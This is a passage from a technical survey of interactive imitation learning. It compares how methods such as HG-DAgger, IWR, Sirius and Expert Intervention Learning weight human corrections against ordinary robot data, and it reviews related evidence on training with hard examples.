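where $q_i$ is the density of the states in which the policy kept control. The proof now limits only the part with $p_i$. Take the earlier robot, whose overseer is in control 2% of the time, and suppose the loss can't exceed 1. A loss of 0.01 on the corrections guarantees only that the overall loss is below about 0.98. With every state labelled, a loss of 0.01 on the data would mean 0.01 overall.

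The overseer saw nothing wrong in the other 98%, but was watching the old policy. Retraining changes a network's behaviour everywhere, as training on the frightened overseer's labels did in the steering example, and nobody has watched the new policy in those states yet. The policy can still do well after losing its worst-case guarantee. HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations supply labels for many ordinary states, though only the ones that the expert visits.

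The same bound gives a reason to concentrate on dangerous states. The value of $u$ is small if a policy can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task. In that case, DAgger's bound grows as $T^2$, like behaviour cloning's. Prakash, Behl and colleagues, in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, point out that dense city traffic is full of such moments. They recommend sampling these "critical states" more often, since a policy that handles them correctly can regain the better bound. However, one of their sampling rules produced an overly cautious driver.

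### The case for data from the boundary

Machine learning has older reasons to value difficult examples. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, affect where the boundary goes. Deleting all the others and training again would produce the same boundary.

*Active learning* uses a similar idea to reduce labelling. The learner trains on a few labelled examples, selects the unlabelled ones expected to be most useful, receives their labels, and trains again. One classic rule selects the inputs on which several models disagree most. EnsembleDAgger's gate uses a similar measure, but for safety.

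In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out when hard examples are better than easy ones for training a perceptron, a simple classifier with a flat boundary. In their analysis, a "teacher" perceptron labels many random inputs. A briefly trained "probe" then ranks the inputs by how close they are to its own boundary, with the closest counting as hardest. Finally, a new perceptron trains on only the hardest fraction.

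If the original dataset was large relative to the number of input dimensions, a perceptron trained on only its hardest examples does better than one trained on a random sample of the same size. If data was scarce, it does worse, and keeping the easiest examples works better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and a learner needs that rough picture before it can make much use of the detail in hard ones. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image network on different amounts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

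The advantage also depends on how good the ranking is. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of the examples doesn't help, even with unlimited data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that selection by difficulty scores generally does poorly when it keeps about 30% of the data or less. An overseer's sense of danger is also a rough ranking, and it kept 2% of the data in the robot example.

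On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues found that selecting photographs by any difficulty measure they tried made the classes more unequal in size. This reduced accuracy until they partly rebalanced the classes. Corrections are similarly unbalanced across actions, as with hard braking in the robot example.

Label quality matters as well. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, compared hard examples with random ones in four simulated settings, which combined little or a lot of data with good or poor labels. Discarding data helped only when there was a lot of data and the labels were good. They then had an image network label ImageNet pictures and trained a second network on a selection of them. Easy examples were the better selection when the labelling network had trained on 160,000 pictures, and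 hard examples were better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

In the best case, training only on hard examples can greatly reduce error. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, showed that for a linear classifier with abundant, correctly labelled data, the best strategy is to keep only about twice as many examples as there are input dimensions, all very near the boundary. With 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, that means keeping 80. The paper's formulas then give an error rate of about 0.02%, compared with about 0.8% for training on everything. This assumes that whoever selects the examples already knows the true boundary. Part of the gain comes from the squared-error loss, which penalises a classifier for being too confident about easy examples.

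Dohmatob got a different answer for regression, where the output is a continuous number such as a steering angle. It is best to use all the data if the labels are correct apart from random noise, but it can be best to keep the easy examples if the labels are systematically wrong. So the strongest theoretical support for hard examples applies to decisions like whether to brake, not to how far to turn the wheel.

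Even for braking, data from near failure isn't quite the same as data from near the boundary between situations that call for braking and similar ones that don't. A car one metre from a wall is well inside the braking region, and any driver would know what to do. Late takeovers miss the moment when braking first became necessary. The gate also discards the states in which the overseer left the policy alone, so most of the examples from the other side of the boundary are missing. A support vector machine can discard its easy examples, but it needs support vectors from both classes to place the boundary.

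### Questions written to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when people collect training data by looking for a model's failures. The researchers hired 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlight the answers, and assigned each writer at random to one of three groups. Writers in two of the groups saw a model's answers as they worked and earned a bonus for every question it got wrong. One group's model was BERT and the other's was ELECTRA, both language models that the researchers had trained on 23,100 earlier question-answer pairs. The third group wrote questions without a model.

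All the groups worked from the same passages and wrote five questions for each. If, say, two of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT, Kaushik and colleagues put those two in a "fooled" training set, two random questions from the same adversarial group in a second set, and two from the ordinary group in a third. The three sets therefore had the same number of questions per passage and the same total, about 11,300 each.

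They trained several models ten times on each set. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from RoBERTa, which nobody had tried to fool. "Earlier data" means the 23,100 pairs from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Training data | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Random adversarial | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
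| Ordinary | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
| Fooled BERT + earlier data | 49.5 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary + earlier data | 41.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on adversarial questions that BERT answered incorrectly raised scores by about 6 points on similar questions, but lowered them by 6.5 points on ordinary questions and almost 10 on Natural Questions. Training on the random adversarial set kept nearly all of the gain with a much smaller loss. That set came from the same writers with the same incentive, but also included questions that BERT answered correctly. Much of the harm therefore came from keeping only the questions BERT got wrong. A gate that keeps only the interventions selects data in a similar way.

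Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 existing question-answering datasets. On nine of them, a BERT model trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than one trained on adversarial questions, often by more than ten points. The main exception was DROP, which requires a lot of arithmetic and was also collected adversarially. On DROP, RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on the fooled set and 24.4% after training on ordinary questions.

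The mix of questions had changed in ways that fit this pattern. In samples of 100 questions each, 7 ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 11 that fooled BERT and 18 random adversarial ones. In held-out sets of 1,130 each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so the writers learned to avoid them. Wrong labels may also have played a part. A model can fail a question just because the writer highlighted the wrong answer, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

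The last two rows of the table show the results of mixing in the earlier data. The loss on Natural Questions almost vanished for all three models, but the loss on the study's own ordinary questions was still large. It grew to nearly 17 points for the model in the table, fell from 21.1 to 16.4 for BERT, and rose from 13.2 to 15.5 for ELECTRA. The earlier data protected performance on questions like those it contained, but not reliably on other ordinary questions. An engineer who mixes old demonstrations with corrections should therefore check that the demonstrations resemble the conditions in which the policy will work.

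The main reason to collect corrections is that a policy's errors lead it into new states. The experiment includes nothing like this, so it measures the harm from the skew better than the benefit.

### Recent tests with language models

Hard examples have worked better in several recent experiments. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) tests which problems to choose when the budget for GRPO training is limited. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a language model produces several answers to each problem and learns from the differences between the good and bad ones. Training on the problems the model failed most often improved performance by up to 47%, while easy problems helped very little. Much of this is due to GRPO itself, since a problem the model always solves gives it no differences to learn from.

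A problem that the model never solves gives it no learning signal. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better on the fourth of five levels of maths problems when the two hardest levels were left out of training than when all five were included. The smaller model reached 29.0% on the fourth level and the larger one 38.1%, after about 45% of the training steps. However, the larger model's accuracy on the easiest level fell from 75.8% to 70.9%. Imitation learning doesn't have quite the same limit, because a correction shows the right action even if the policy would never have found it.

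These models had also learned a great deal before they were trained on the hard examples, and that can help a lot. Sorscher and colleagues took an image network already trained on a large general collection and fine-tuned it on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10. It did at least as well as when they used all of CIFAR-10. But prior training doesn't always protect ordinary performance, as Xu and colleagues found with their robots.

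*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) tests how accurately a model translates specialist terms when the share of hard examples in its training data varies but the amount of data stays fixed. Averaged over three language pairs, accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. General translation quality did not fall. The model trained only on easy examples scored 66.5 on chrF, which measures similarity to a reference translation, and all the mixtures with hard examples scored between 67.0 and 67.4.

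A training set in which only one quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71% of the full gain. For English to German, the pair closest to the languages in the training data, a set that was three quarters hard did slightly better than one that was entirely hard.

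## How do DAgger-style methods rebalance corrections and ordinary data?

HG-DAgger adds each round's corrections to the initial demonstrations and weights every example equally, so the balance between them depends on how much of each people collected. In Xu and colleagues' retrained robots, for example, the demonstrations far outweighed the corrections. Later methods set the balance deliberately. Many also use the robot's own actions while it had control, which HG-DAgger discards. In the robot example, these account for 58,800 of the 60,000 states.

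### Intervention Weighted Regression

Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding the robot's actions from the training data changes where it makes its next mistakes. Suppose a robot arm always brings a coffee pod to the machine slightly too far to the left, and the overseer takes over each time to guide it in. HG-DAgger keeps the corrections, which begin at that spot, but discards the robot's approach to it. Retraining changes the network's behaviour everywhere, so the new policy may arrive too far to the right, where it has no corrections to copy. If the robot's approach stays in the training data, the new policy will probably arrive on the left again, where the corrections apply.

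Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the robot's actions but gives the corrections more weight. Manipulation tasks contain *bottlenecks*, such as fitting the pod into its holder, where only a narrow range of movements works. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and return control just after it, so the timing of their interventions marks the hard parts of the task. IWR trains on the mixture

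$$q(s,a) \propto \alpha\,\rho_I(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a), \qquad \alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_R|}{|\mathcal{D}_I|},$$

where $\rho_I$ describes the examples from interventions, $\rho_R$ describes those in which the robot had control, and $|\mathcal{D}_I|$ and $|\mathcal{D}_R|$ are the numbers of each. In the robot example, $\alpha$ is 58,800 divided by 1,200, or 49. This choice makes each kind of data half of the mixture, provided that $\rho_I$ and $\rho_R$ count examples. If each were a density that adds up to one, a weight of 49 would give the corrections 98%. In practice, the training program draws equal numbers of examples from the two datasets and minimises

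$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s_I) - a_I \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\theta(s_R) - a_R \rVert^2 .$$

The effect on the skew is easy to work out. Leaving the initial demonstrations aside, the density of a state in the training mixture, relative to the robot's experience, is

$$\frac{p(s)}{d(s)} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{g(s)}{Z} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-g(s)}{1-Z}.$$

With $Z = 0.02$, a state in which the overseer always has control is 25 times as common in training as in experience. It would be 50 times as common if training used only the corrections. A state in which the robot always has control is about half as common in training as in experience, and it would be absent if training used only the corrections.

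Mandlekar and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep the robot's data. Write $\tau$ for a whole run of the task, $R(\tau)$ for its return (the total reward) and $p_{\pi_\theta}$ for the distribution of runs that the policy produces. For any distribution $q$ of runs in the training data,

$$J(\theta,q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}\big[\log R(\tau) + \log p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big]$$

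is a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected return. People and engineers can raise it in turns. By intervening, the overseer changes $q$ so that more of the recorded runs succeed. The engineers then hold $q$ fixed and fit the policy to it by behaviour cloning. The last two terms penalise a $q$ that strays far from what the policy does, and a dataset of corrections alone strays a long way. The theory doesn't say that the two kinds of data should have equal shares. Mandlekar and colleagues chose that split because it worked well on all their datasets without tuning.

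IWR was tested on a simulated arm that had to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring. One operator recorded 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds for each method. Each round ended when the interventions contained about a third as many examples as the demonstrations. The table gives success rates. "IWR without balancing" keeps all the data but samples it uniformly.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
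|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 57.3% | 62.7% | 75.3% |
| IWR without balancing | 76.0% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| IWR | 84.0% | 90.7% | 87.3% |

The policy trained on the initial demonstrations succeeded in 58.0% of attempts, so one round of corrections did not improve HG-DAgger's success rate. A policy trained on extra demonstrations, with as many human examples as three rounds of interventions, reached 76.7%. By that measure, corrections were no better than additional ordinary data until IWR rebalanced them.

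Each of these scores is an average over three training runs, and for each run Mandlekar and colleagues used the saved version of the network that did best in 50 test attempts. Choosing the best of several noisy results inflates every score. The standard deviations for HG-DAgger and IWR range from about 3 to 10 points, so the 27-point gap after the first round is more convincing than the 12-point gap at the end.

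Mandlekar and colleagues swapped the final datasets between methods to test whether IWR won only because its better policies led to better data in later rounds. IWR reached 87.3% on the data collected with HG-DAgger, the same as on its own, so it didn't depend on having better data. On IWR's data, HG-DAgger improved from 75.3% to 81.3%, and the unbalanced variant rose from 74.7% to 86.0%, almost level with IWR. Balancing therefore mattered much less on that dataset, perhaps because better policies had produced the robot's actions in it.

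A second simulated task, making coffee, gave similar results with three operators. Average success rose from 52.0% to 69.6% with HG-DAgger and to 87.5% with IWR.

### Sirius and its four classes of data

IWR treats everything outside an intervention alike, including the original demonstrations. Sirius, the system behind the four tasks on which Liu and colleagues tracked intervention rates, divides the data more finely. It has separate classes for demonstrations, interventions, robot actions just before an intervention, and all other robot actions. Each example in class $c$ gets the weight

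$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share that the engineers want it to have. Liu and colleagues set the share of interventions to one half, as in IWR. They gave the last 15 robot actions before each intervention, about two seconds, a share of zero. Demonstrations kept their natural share, and the other robot actions made up the rest.

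Suppose engineers add 20,000 demonstration states to the 60,000 in the robot example. With a two-second reaction time, 800 of the robot's states fall just before an intervention.

| Class | States | Natural share | Share in IWR | Share in Sirius | Weight in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20,000 | 25% | 12.7% | 25% | 1 |
| Interventions | 1,200 | 1.5% | 50% | 50% | 33 |
| Just before interventions | 800 | 1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
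| Other robot actions | 58,000 | 72.5% | 36.8% | 25% | 0.34 |

IWR halves the influence of the demonstrations, while Sirius makes room for the corrections by reducing the influence of the robot's own actions. Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve the demonstrations' influence because the robot performs poorly in the early rounds, when its own actions are a worse guide to ordinary behaviour.

They tested Sirius on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. After three rounds, it had the highest success rate on all four. They report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot, although each real result comes from a single training run and 32 attempts. A network trained on the same data without weighting the examples did much worse, which they attribute to its copying poor behaviour. Weighting clearly mattered here, whereas in Byrd and Lipton's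 image classifiers its effect had mostly faded by the end of training.

Liu and colleagues also varied the weights on the first round of data from the two simulated tasks. Success peaked when interventions made up half of the training mixture, and fell when the share was larger or smaller. The largest share they tried gave the robot's own actions no weight, which leaves the same kinds of data as HG-DAgger. They then took demonstrations, interventions and the actions just before interventions, and weighted one class at a time like other robot actions. Success fell in all three cases.

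In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how much ordinary data the robot needed by storing only 500 runs, out of over 3,000 on one task and over 1,600 on the other. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first worked as well as keeping everything, or slightly better, and training reached a 90% success rate twice as fast. Deleting runs at random, by age, or starting with those with the most interventions worked less well. Most uneventful runs were apparently redundant, but the remaining runs still contained ordinary states between interventions, so the result doesn't show that the robot could have done without such states.

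Weighting by class has since spread to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *DexHiL* (2026) uses it to train one for tasks that need a dexterous hand.

### Does keeping the robot's actions teach its mistakes?

The robot was in control when it went wrong, so training on its actions might teach it to go wrong again.

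In most states the danger is small, because the robot's own actions teach it almost nothing new. If the policy always gives the same action in the same state, the squared loss on those actions is zero at the policy's current weights, and so is the gradient. The examples keep its behaviour the same in those states while the corrections change it elsewhere, which is why Mandlekar and colleagues describe them as regularisation. Faults the overseer didn't correct tend to persist, but training on them doesn't make them worse.

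The moments before a takeover are different because the robot needs to act differently in those states. In the robot example, they make up only about 0.7% of IWR's mixture if there are no demonstrations. But few other examples show the same states, so the copied mistakes may determine what the new policy does there. It could learn to make the mistake and then recover.

Sirius's results suggest that this happens, since success fell when Liu and colleagues treated those moments like any other robot actions. Xu and colleagues found something similar on their book task. They got the best policy by sampling the moments just after the start of a correction four times as often as usual, but success fell when they also sampled the moments just before it more often.

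It therefore makes sense to keep the robot's actions but drop the last few before each takeover. However, a fixed window is crude, because it leaves part of the mistake in the data when the overseer reacts more slowly than usual and removes good actions when the overseer reacts quickly.

Another option is to use the mistake as a negative example. Many current policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time, so when a person takes over, the robot has a plan it never carries out. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) pairs this plan with what the person did from the same state over the same length of time, and trains the policy to prefer the person's movements.

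The same objection applies to human actions. *ROVE* (2026) treats interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad, because such complex bodies are hard to control remotely. Giving every correction a large weight would then increase the influence of the bad ones too.

### Weighting movements by their results

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, weight each movement by how much closer it brought the robot to finishing the task, whoever was in control. They estimate this from the recorded runs, without training a separate network to judge progress:

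1. They take a snapshot of every run each half second and treat the snapshots as points in a graph. Links between successive snapshots have a cost equal to the time between them.
2. They link snapshots from different runs if these look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. The more the images differ, the more the link costs.
3. A shortest-path search backwards from the successful endings gives the least remaining cost from every snapshot.
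4. They convert this into a progress score between 0 and 1, and fill in the moments between snapshots by interpolation.

Let $\Delta$ be the change in progress over one second of movement, and let $d$ be the furthest that progress falls below its starting value during that second. With the default settings, the movement gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\tanh(20\,\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta > 0.002 \text{ and } d \le 0.03, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

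Accepted movements have weights between about 1.02 and 1.5, so the method is mostly a filter. On a task of fitting a part into a socket, it rejected a quarter of all movements. Robot actions just before an intervention kept on average 42% of the weight of normal ones, whereas Sirius would have given them none. The method needs the links between runs to lower these weights. Without them, no failed run connects to a successful ending, and actions just before an intervention get as much weight as any others.

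The rule also finds useful stretches within failed runs and removes clumsy ones from human demonstrations. It doesn't give interventions extra weight for being interventions, so apart from the filtering, the balance between corrections and ordinary data stays close to that of the collected data.

Li and colleagues compared the method with weighting every recorded action equally, including the robot's mistakes. The table shows the success rates of three vision-language-action models at inserting a graphics card into a motherboard.

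| Model | Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Equal | 0% | 8% | 17% | 63% |
| X-VLA | Graph | 0% | 14% | 67% | 92% |
| SmolVLA | Equal | 0% | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| SmolVLA | Graph | 0% | 10% | 12% | 35% |
| π0.5 | Equal | 3% | 12% | 18% | 55% |
| π0.5 | Graph | 3% | 14% | 69% | 93% |

Copying everything equally worked to some extent but was far slower. On all four tasks, graph weights also ended ahead of two methods that rely on trained networks, including advantage weighting, a technique from offline reinforcement learning. The experiments did not compare the graph with IWR's equal split or Sirius's classes, so it's unclear how much of the gain needs a graph and how much would come from dropping the two seconds before each takeover.

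In a small test on new runs, the progress scores mostly separated failures from successes. With a graph built from 100 successful demonstrations of tightening screws, all 17 new failures ended with a progress score of zero, and the scores misclassified 2 of 18 new successes. But two snapshots can look alike even when the robot can't get from one to the other, which creates a false shortcut. The shortest path may also involve too much force or risk a collision, since the costs ignore both. And a deliberate pause gets no weight, because it makes no progress.

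### Fixed quotas

A simpler way to control the balance is to fix the share of each kind of data that the network trains on. On average, drawing an example ten times as often has the same effect as multiplying its loss by ten, but it makes training less erratic. If corrections are 2% of the data, 72% of random batches of 16 examples contain none. With loss weights, a correction that does appear then causes a large update. Including a fixed share of corrections in every batch avoids this swing between batches.

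The winning entry in the 2026 MetaFine Open Competition, a contest in precise tabletop manipulation, used quotas of this sort. In *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for each of five tasks. When a policy failed in testing, they had a scripted expert continue from some of the states the policy had reached, and added the recordings to the training data. They also set up some failures themselves and recorded the recoveries, but left out the actions that had created the failures. Whenever they trained on these recordings, they used quotas to keep ordinary demonstrations in every batch.

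Zheng and colleagues had rejected a policy for toggling a switch because it got worse on a reserve set of scenes after they trained it without the earlier data sources. Quotas for ordinary data didn't always prevent losses. Some early policies for grasping a bottle got better at gripping the body but worse at gripping the cap. In a task of inserting letters into a board, new demonstrations for the letter o raised its success from 82.5% to 97.5% on the development scenes. Success on C fell from 100% to 98.75%, although its demonstrations hadn't changed. That drop could be chance, but it's a reason to test each instruction separately, as Zheng and colleagues did. They changed the demonstrations and the sampling together, so we can't tell from their results how much the quotas helped.

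In *VLX-Go*, Lee, Ying and Zhao (2026) fixed the data mix for a whole training run. They first trained a simulated robot on demonstrations to follow a person described in words. Then the robot drove itself while a scripted expert labeled every state, as in the original DAgger. They fine-tuned it on 390,000 examples, 20% from these drives and 80% from demonstrations.

When other people were around to distract the robot, success rose from 55.80% to 58.22%, and collisions fell from 170 to 142 in 1,405 episodes. When several people fitted the description about equally well, success barely changed, from 60.64% to 60.93%, and collisions rose from 132 to 146. With only one person present, collisions rose from 69 to 74. These changes are small for such a noisy test, since about 23% of episodes had a different outcome when Lee and colleagues reran the same policy. They didn't try other ratios, so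 their results don't show that 20% is the best.

The labels were a bigger problem for Lee and colleagues. The expert knew where everyone was, so it ordered a confident pursuit even when the robot couldn't see the person it was meant to follow. Training on these labels taught the robot to speed up without seeing anyone, which sharply increased collisions. They therefore kept a state only if the person was well in view at a suitable distance, if the robot was too close, or if it had lost sight of the person within the last two seconds. Many of the states they kept were ordinary, so the share of examples from near failure was probably well below 20%.

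### Leaving the original policy unchanged

Instead of mixing corrections into the policy's own training data, engineers can freeze the policy and train a second, smaller network to adjust its output. Xu and colleagues do this in Compliant Residual DAgger. The robot executes

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t,$$

where $a_t^{\text{base}}$ is the original policy's movement and $\Delta a_t$ is the adjustment, or *residual*. The residual network has only about 2 MB of trainable weights and runs at 50 steps a second. It also receives readings from a force sensor, which the original policy doesn't have, and outputs how hard the robot should press.

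The corrections come from a person who holds a handle on the robot's arm and pushes while the policy keeps running. The person can feel which way the policy is driving the arm and adjust the motion gently. A full takeover often causes a jolt, which ends up in the data.

The table compares success rates after 50 correction episodes. The figures for retraining and fine-tuning are averages over three ways of collecting corrections.

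| Method | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections alone | 10% | 5% |
| Retraining on demonstrations and corrections | 38% | 25% |
| Residual with force, corrections by takeover | 55% | 40% |
| Residual with force, corrections by pushing | 100% | 70% |

The force sensor accounts for much of the gain. The best method without it reached 55% on the books and 50% on the belt. A residual network without force sensing succeeded in 70% of book attempts up to the last stage, but only 35% by the end, because it didn't push the books firmly against the shelf. Its final success rate was slightly below the original policy's, so a separate network isn't enough by itself.

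Freezing the original policy does not fully protect ordinary behaviour either. The residual network acts in every state, and if it is trained only on corrections, it may adjust movements that were already right. Xu and colleagues therefore included the stretches without corrections and labelled them with an adjustment of zero. They also recorded a few runs in which the person held the handle throughout and made only tiny changes or none. The residual network needs ordinary data just as a single policy would, but it uses that data to learn when to leave the original policy's actions unchanged.

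Updating the residual network several times worked worse than training it once. Xu and colleagues trained one version on 20 episodes and then updated it after every 10 more, for a total of 50. It became unstable, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time on the book task. A version trained once on all 50 episodes succeeded every time. They also advise against using the method until the original policy succeeds in at least 10 to 20% of attempts.

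### Generating more corrections

Heavy weights have a built-in limit, because they make the network see the same few corrections over and over. In Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, a simulator turns 10 human interventions into 1,000 different ones. The robot in these experiments has a wrong estimate of where an object is, for example because of a noisy sensor, and must recover when it touches something unexpected. Each synthetic intervention takes four steps:

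1. The simulator puts the object in a new place and gives the robot a new wrong estimate.
2. The robot's policy runs until it makes contact in the wrong place.
3. The program picks one of the human recoveries and shifts it so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object. The robot moves to the start of this path and follows it.
4. If the task succeeds, the program saves the recovery and discards the robot's mistake. Otherwise it discards the whole run.

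Hoque and colleagues added the 1,000 synthetic interventions to 1,000 ordinary demonstrations, which a similar program had generated from 10 human demonstrations. The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks in which the robot's estimate was wrong. In the weighted condition, training sampled the 10 human interventions as often as all the demonstrations combined, much as IWR would.

| Training data | Fit a nut on a peg | Assemble two pieces | Insert a coffee pod |
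|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Plus 10 interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Plus 10 interventions, weighted | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| Plus 1,000 synthetic interventions | 98% | 70% | 80% |

Weighting helped on two tasks but not on the third, and Hoque and colleagues conclude that the policy overfitted to the 10 interventions. Each score is the best that any saved version of the network achieved in 50 attempts, so these figures are also biased upward, but the gaps are very large.

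The variety of the mistakes matters as well as the number of recoveries. When Hoque and colleagues skipped step 2 and reused the 10 recorded mistakes, success fell to 86%, 52% and 42%. Each synthetic intervention also helps less than a human one. On the two-piece task, 100 synthetic interventions gave 24% success, while 100 human ones gave 46%. But 1,000 synthetic interventions require only 3.6 minutes of human work, compared with 29.9 minutes for 100 human ones, and 5,000 of them raised success to 88%. The method requires the objects' positions during data generation, and it suits only rigid objects and slow movements, so it would be hard to use for a task like folding a shirt.

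One of the experiments also measured performance under normal conditions. The robot had to pick up a nut and put it on a peg, but the nut's handle could be on the usual side or the opposite side, and the robot couldn't tell which until its grasp missed. A policy trained only on demonstrations of the usual shape succeeded every time on that shape and never on the other. After training with synthetic interventions, it succeeded in 88% of 50 attempts with the unusual shape, but its success rate with the usual shape fell to 92%, or four failures in 50 attempts.

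## What can be learned from the moments when the overseer did nothing?

IWR and Sirius treat the robot's own actions in ordinary states as examples to copy. But an overseer who watches without stepping in has judged only that the robot's behaviour is acceptable. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) builds a training method on that judgement, which lets the robot also learn from states where the overseer made no corrections.

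An overseer's inaction is stronger evidence that an action was good if the overseer reliably catches bad ones. Suppose 5% of a robot's actions are bad, and the overseer steps in on 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. When the overseer does nothing, the chance that the action was bad falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If the overseer misses half of the bad actions, it falls only to 2.6%. If the overseer isn't watching and never steps in, it stays at 5%.

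### When silence doesn't mean approval

Treating silence as approval assumes that the overseer pays attention, applies the same standard throughout and reacts in time.

Attention matters more as the policy improves. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, proved a limit on how often a person and a policy sharing control will do something the person doesn't want. Per step, the rate is at most

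$$\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi,$$

where $\kappa$ is how often the overseer lets a bad action through, $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the overseer's own actions, and $\psi$ is the share of time the overseer is in control. If the overseer controls the robot 2% of the time and errs in 5% of those steps, the second term is only 0.1%. Missing bad actions in 1% of steps would matter ten times as much. Peng and colleagues kept their sessions under an hour and had people rest for at least three hours afterwards.

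An overseer with an inconsistent standard will label some bad states as good and some good states as bad. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of their method, reports a test of this in a racing game with a trained network as the expert. The network often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, which produced both kinds of error. Policies trained on its interventions improved quickly at first, then stopped improving.

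In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 steps. They scored the robot's actions with a separately trained value function, which estimates how well the task will go from each state. On average, the action at the moment of a takeover scored hardly worse than the actions people let pass. But over the steps before a takeover, the estimated value had stopped rising or had fallen. People were reacting to a lack of progress, so when they did nothing, they were judging the robot's recent behaviour more than any single action.

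### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), trains a function $Q(s,a)$ that gives each action in each state a cost. The policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. The overseer's behaviour puts constraints on this function, with a threshold $b$ between acceptable and bad:

- If the overseer stayed silent, $Q(s,a) \le b$ for the robot's action.
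- If a takeover followed within a short window, $Q(s,a) > b$ for the robot's action.
- While the overseer was in control, the overseer's action must have a lower cost than every other action.

Each violated constraint adds to the training loss in proportion to the size of the violation. In a state where the overseer did nothing, training therefore pushes the robot's action below the threshold. Once the action is there, the constraint adds no more loss, so the policy can still choose a better action. The first two constraints require only that the overseer have a stop button, so corrections are optional.

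Spencer and colleagues use a small example to show what HG-DAgger misses. A robot can turn left or right at a junction. Left leads to a place where the expert always takes over, while right is safe. HG-DAgger has labels only for that place, so a policy that copies the expert perfectly there has zero loss, even if it turns left every time and needs rescuing. EIL penalises the left turn because a takeover follows it.

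Spencer and colleagues also trained a one-tenth scale car to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using a cost function that was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. EIL marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger needed less data to drive without collisions, 560 steps in total compared with 1,120 for EIL. However, its final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. They attribute this to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL's data also included the smooth driving that nobody had interrupted. The experiment covered only one turn, but it is direct evidence that learning from the moments when the overseer did nothing can improve ordinary behaviour.

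An overseer's inaction is most useful when the overseer is neither too strict nor too lenient. In Spencer and colleagues' simulations, a very strict expert was nearly always in control, so the car seldom had a chance to make mistakes. The car learned little from a very lenient expert, who hardly ever stepped in.

### RLIF

EIL needs someone to choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, leave that to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to maximise its total reward. The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The value of an action is then

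$$Q(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{takeover after step } k]\Big],$$

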